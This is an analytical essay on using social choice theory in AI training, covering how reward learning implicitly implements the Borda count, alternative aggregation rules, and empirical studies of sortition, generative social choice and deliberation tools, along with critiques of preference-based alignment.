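Conitzer and colleagues' argument for social choice in AI training hardly relies on civic deployments, so weak evidence from those deployments barely weakens it. They cite no results from a citizens' assembly or a participatory budget. They mainly argue that developers already combine conflicting judgments, often by opaque or flawed methods, and that social choice research, which has addressed this problem since the 1950s, can help them avoid known mistakes. They also leave open whether the norms of voting apply to AI. A developer might have good reason to give a doctor's rating of a medical answer more weight than a layperson's, whereas a city gives every resident an equal vote.

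One proposal is to add an explicit vote to RLHF. Developers would ask a small jury, rather than one person, to rank several responses to a prompt. They would then combine the jurors' rankings with a rule chosen in advance and train the reward model on the result. Another version trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate any response, then combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample. This needs fewer real ratings per prompt, but the votes are predicted rather than cast by people.

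### Why reward learning contains a Borda count

The link between reward learning and the Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues describe, doesn't depend on cities either. The proof for the idealised case is short. Training adjusts the scores until the reward model's predictions fit people's comparisons as closely as possible. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate:

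actual win rate of y = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here r(y) is the score of response y, z is a randomly drawn rival, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response that wins more often against random rivals must have a higher score. This win rate is the response's Borda count.

This rule has a weakness that matters for language models. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, and the developer then adds B2, a near-copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse.

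| | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate without B2 | 60% | 40% | |
| Win rate with B2 | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Once a copy of B is added, B gets the highest score because it wins every comparison with the copy, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how often each version happened to appear. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

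Many developers also replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A then wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and B2 wins none, so A comes first. Ranking options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win is called the Copeland rule. The replacement therefore changes the voting rule, and in this example the winner, although developers treat it as removing noise. *Differential Voting* (2026) likewise finds that different loss functions, the formulas that penalise a reward model's wrong predictions, reproduce different classical voting rules.

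Reward learning contains an aggregation rule whether or not cities use Equal Shares, so this argument doesn't depend on civic evidence. But the theorem doesn't show which rule people would prefer. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot answering political questions for the whole public, though it may also make the chatbot's poetry dull.

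Halpern and colleagues describe a standard by which theory does favour an alternative rule. Suppose each response gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and the aim is to maximise the average benefit. Comparisons show what people prefer but not how strongly, so any rule will sometimes choose badly. A rule's "distortion" is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of what the rule chooses. η measures how consistently people pick the response that benefits them more. When η is large, the distortion of the Borda count can be at least about η. A method called Nash learning from human feedback keeps it to about half of η, the lowest any rule can guarantee with this kind of data.

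Nash learning trains a model to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons with any rival model, without using scores. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model learns to vary its response. This is a real argument for changing the rule, though it concerns the worst case and assumes the goal is average benefit. Equal Shares, sortition and Polis all work differently, so their record neither supports nor weakens this argument.

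### From a town budget to a language model

Anyone who uses the success of civic algorithms to argue for social choice in AI training has to show that the aggregation rule caused the success, that the same kind of success matters for AI, that the result holds when feedback is sparse and covers few of the possible responses, and that the trained model keeps the property the rule was meant to provide.

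In the recounts, the rule itself reduced the number of excluded voters. Turnout, completed projects and satisfaction all had plausible causes besides the rule. There is only weak evidence that bridging chooses better Community Notes than a majority would.

It is doubtful that measuring how many voters are excluded matters as much for AI. A town can fund thirty projects, so a group that loses on one can win on another. A chatbot usually gives one response to a prompt, so there is nothing to divide proportionally. Developers could apply a proportional rule to a long list of principles, or have the chatbot present several answers together, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest. They can also give different users different responses, which a town cannot do with a park, so users who want short answers and users who want long ones can both get them without a vote.

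A collective decision is harder to avoid when a response to one user could harm somebody else. The main concern then is often to protect people from an unacceptable outcome rather than to give each group its share. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options society should permit. Under one of them, a group with 20 percent of the voters can block an option if none of its members approve of it and they all prefer the same set of other options, provided that set contains more than 80 percent of all the options. Dong and colleagues tested a range of rules on five datasets, which included ethical evaluations of AI, and found that the rules that can violate the paper's principles in theory also violated them in the data. They assume, without testing it, that people would regard the permitted options as legitimate. Evidence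 for a rule that funds projects such as flower beds doesn't carry over to a rule for blocking harmful options.

The civic evidence gives almost no help in judging whether the result holds when feedback is sparse. Equal Shares needs each voter's full ballot, and everyone in Wieliczka chose from the same list of projects. In Anthropic's Polis exercise, about 1,000 people cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, so the average participant voted on about 3 percent of them. Standard RLHF data can be even sparser, with each person comparing a few responses that hardly anyone else has seen.

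Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care about the choice looks the same as one split evenly between two strongly opposed groups, because both produce a 50–50 result. A rule designed to protect large, like-minded groups can't work without data on which people are alike. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart, so developers could fix part of the problem by asking each person for a second comparison.

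The reward model must also score responses that nobody has rated. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats feedback as a random sample of people and issues. It proves that, for yes/no issues, a majority decision based on a large enough sample will be nearly as good for the whole population as the best available option. A more flexible decision-making system needs a larger sample, and halving the allowed error takes about four times as much data. This gives some reason for optimism, but the proof assumes random sampling, and paid raters and developer-chosen prompts aren't random samples of the public and the questions people will ask.

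When a reward model generalises, it can contradict a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a very simple model can use only the length of a response. Everyone prefers a 110-word response to a 100-word one because it adds a useful example, and everyone prefers both to a rambling 500-word response. The model can either reward length or penalise it. Penalising length fits two of the three comparisons, so the model wrongly scores the 100-word response above the 110-word one. Real reward models use far more information, but Halpern and colleagues report that richer models can fail in the same way. In the idealised case, where every response can have any score, the Borda count never makes this mistake.

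**Does the trained model keep the property?** Civic deployments provide no evidence on this question because they have no step comparable to training. A town simply builds the projects that win, whereas a developer uses the scores to train a language model, which can distort the result. In the ideal case, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and 60 percent of people prefer A. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the split in opinion. If β is 5, it gives A 88 percent of the time, and if β is 10, 98 percent. At that strength, the model almost never gives the response the minority prefers, even though the scores were accurate.

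The civic evidence therefore supports a causal claim about who gets a funded project, but it does not cover most of what makes AI training difficult.

### Tests in which people judged the results

Researchers have also tested social choice methods directly on computer systems. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a service that transports donated food and must balance efficiency against fairness when deciding where each donation goes. Participants each built a computer model of their own views, and the models then voted on their behalf. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* also reports that procedural fairness improved.

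The donation-matching system shows that people can hand repeated decisions to a model of their own preferences. But matching a donation to a recipient is much easier than choosing among all the responses a chatbot could write. The reported gain came from involving people in the design, so it doesn't show that one way of combining their votes was better than another.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, came closer to testing aggregation in a language model. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters then generated statements meant to win as much approval as possible from the whole group, and the participants rated them. More than 70 percent of the time, they preferred its statements to those of models that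 had only been prompted.

In a more relevant comparison, the full system also beat an otherwise similar model that lacked the final step of ranking candidate statements. This suggests that choosing among candidates by predicted approval adds something beyond ordinary training, but it doesn't show which rule should be used to choose. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, so the system was responding to individual views and not just producing pleasant generalities.

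The Habermas Machine, a later system, lets people criticise a draft statement and then revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* puts the preference at a modest 56 percent. Participants found the AI statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. The findings also held in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population.

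These results show that a system trained to win a group's approval can do so. However, the human mediators differed from the machine in writing style as well as in how they weighed opinions, so clearer prose could explain much of the 56 percent preference for the machine's statements. The groups were also judging statements about opinions that all their members had just supplied, whereas most of a chatbot's users played no part in its training.

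Generative social choice is the method most similar to proportional voting. It uses a language model to write a short list of statements and a voting procedure to ensure that the list represents participants in proportion to their numbers. An early pilot with hundreds of Americans produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) calls that implementation largely a proof of concept and extends the method to lists with a limit on total length.

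Boehmer and colleagues' procedure resembles Equal Shares but allocates words instead of money. A statement that takes up a tenth of the list needs the support of a tenth of the participants, who then count as represented and leave the process. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a list with one equally long statement for each side would include everybody but misrepresent how opinion is divided. The procedure's stronger guarantee gives the majority nine-tenths of the space. This guarantee weakens gradually if the language model makes mistakes about what people would support.

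In tests on drug reviews and a discussion hosted on Polis, the method did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality. But a language model estimated people's satisfaction from what they had written. The method also produces a list of statements rather than a trained model, so the tests cover the voting procedure but not the difficulties that come with a reward model. As with Equal Shares, the evaluators are close to the methods. Ariel Procaccia co-wrote this paper, *WeBuildAI*, the survey by Halpern and colleagues, and the *Nature* paper on sortition.

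### Models trained on differently combined feedback

Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Huang and colleagues, trained a model on principles drawn from public votes on Polis. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its overall performance as equal or better. This shows that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But the two models had different principles written by different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Polis's ranking rule. Training another model on the statements with the most votes would have done that.

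It is also uncertain how closely such a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows any particular principle. This limits what we can learn from studies that evaluate only the principles. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, 51 people compared two complete sets of principles produced by different algorithms and 50 others rated individual principles, but nobody judged a model trained on them.

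Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested sortition as a way to choose whose feedback counts. They started with 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people and used the algorithm from the *Nature* paper to draw a panel of 145 that matched the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on only the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's. They also trained a third on everyone's comparisons, but weighted each person by their probability of being drawn for the panel.

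GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well the answers followed the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8 percent of comparisons, while the weighted model beat it in only 52 percent.

The gap between those two figures counts against the claim that representativeness produced the improvement. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting people by their selection probability gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery might draw. If a representative mix of people were the main cause, the weighted model should have done about as well as the panel's model. The panel may have been a lucky draw, or training repeatedly on a small set of comparisons may have helped. All the models had the same number of training steps, so each of the panel's comparisons came up about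 twenty times, compared with twice for the full set. The researchers retrained the panel's model with fewer steps and it still came first, which makes repetition a less likely explanation. However, they drew only one panel, and only 56 of its 145 members were in the US.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing aggregation rules. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement.

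| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while majority voting leaves at most 1,761 and requiring full agreement leaves only about 260. Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare, because both reduce the ratings to one per response, and averaging still did much better. Majority voting barely beat using a single person's rating, which makes sense because a majority of three isn't much more reliable than one person.

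Choosing between averaging and majority voting also affected toxicity about twice as much as choosing between women's and men's ratings for training. So the aggregation rule can substantially affect a trained model, which is an important part of the case for social choice. But lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation, because if the raters were fairly tolerant of rude language, a model that accurately reflected their views would score worse on this test. GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85 percent of the time.

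Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, measured representation. They trained a small model to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions, and combined the countries' scores by taking the lowest, the highest, the average, or a version that gives more weight to countries whose answers the model had predicted badly. The weighted version reached about 0.99 on a fairness index from 0 to 1 with some ways of scoring the answers.

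A high value on that index can be misleading. If the model scores 0.9 for one country and 0.7 for another, the index is above 0.98. If it scores 0.5 for both, the index rises to 1, although the model does worse for both countries. The index therefore has to be read alongside the average score, on which Srewa and colleagues report that their method remained competitive. However, the targets were another model's predictions of each country's survey answers, and predicting survey answers is a different task from answering somebody's question.

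This study and those by Ali and colleagues and Sana and colleagues show that the way developers select and combine feedback can change a model's behaviour. None of them asked people which trained model's responses they preferred, so they don't show whether the people represented would notice the change or like it. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

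### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think a better aggregation rule would solve the wrong problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences represent human values poorly, because a person's choice between two responses doesn't record the reasons for it and some values can't be placed on a common scale. The paper proposes instead to align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, just as people expect a doctor or a judge to follow professional standards rather than simply do what most people want.

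They also want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on those standards, which gives defenders of social choice a reply. People will disagree about what a good assistant should do, and if negotiation doesn't settle the disagreement, somebody needs a rule for deciding. Collective Constitutional AI already asks people to vote on principles rather than on individual responses. But this reply supports using a voting rule to choose standards, and gives little support to improving the rule implicit in a reward model.

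*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who vote on principles may endorse an abstract one, such as "respect autonomy", without having thought about it. If they have no opinion, no aggregation rule can recover one, and if their answers depend on how the question is asked, a different procedure would produce a different set of principles. Civic experiments give this worry some support, since the ballot format changed the winning answer on most of the Covid-19 questions that Hausladen and colleagues studied.

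Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge the problem but are wary of correcting people's answers to reveal their "true" values, because someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A more modest response is to ask about the same principle in two equivalent ways and check whether people answer consistently. Developers could then give less weight to results that depend on the wording, whichever rule they use.

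*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even for people who rejected them. Polis reduces this problem by favouring statements with support in every opinion group, but it can't eliminate it. Any shared rule, including one written entirely by a company, also applies to people who reject it, so the objection is an argument for limiting how much a single set of principles decides.

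Other critics accept voting but think democracy also requires continuing oversight, public discussion and a say in what gets decided, none of which a formula for combining ratings provides. Similarly, *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the Habermas Machine's results as statistically sound but argues that AI should support human deliberation and its personal side.

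Bachmann and colleagues largely agree. They say they use social choice to analyse decisions and don't claim that democracy consists of adding up preferences. They also point out that many important choices come before anyone compares two responses, including whether to build a system, what data to train it on and what counts as success. In Aarau, too, city staff decided which projects were feasible before residents voted, and counting votes fairly has limited value if the important options have already been excluded.
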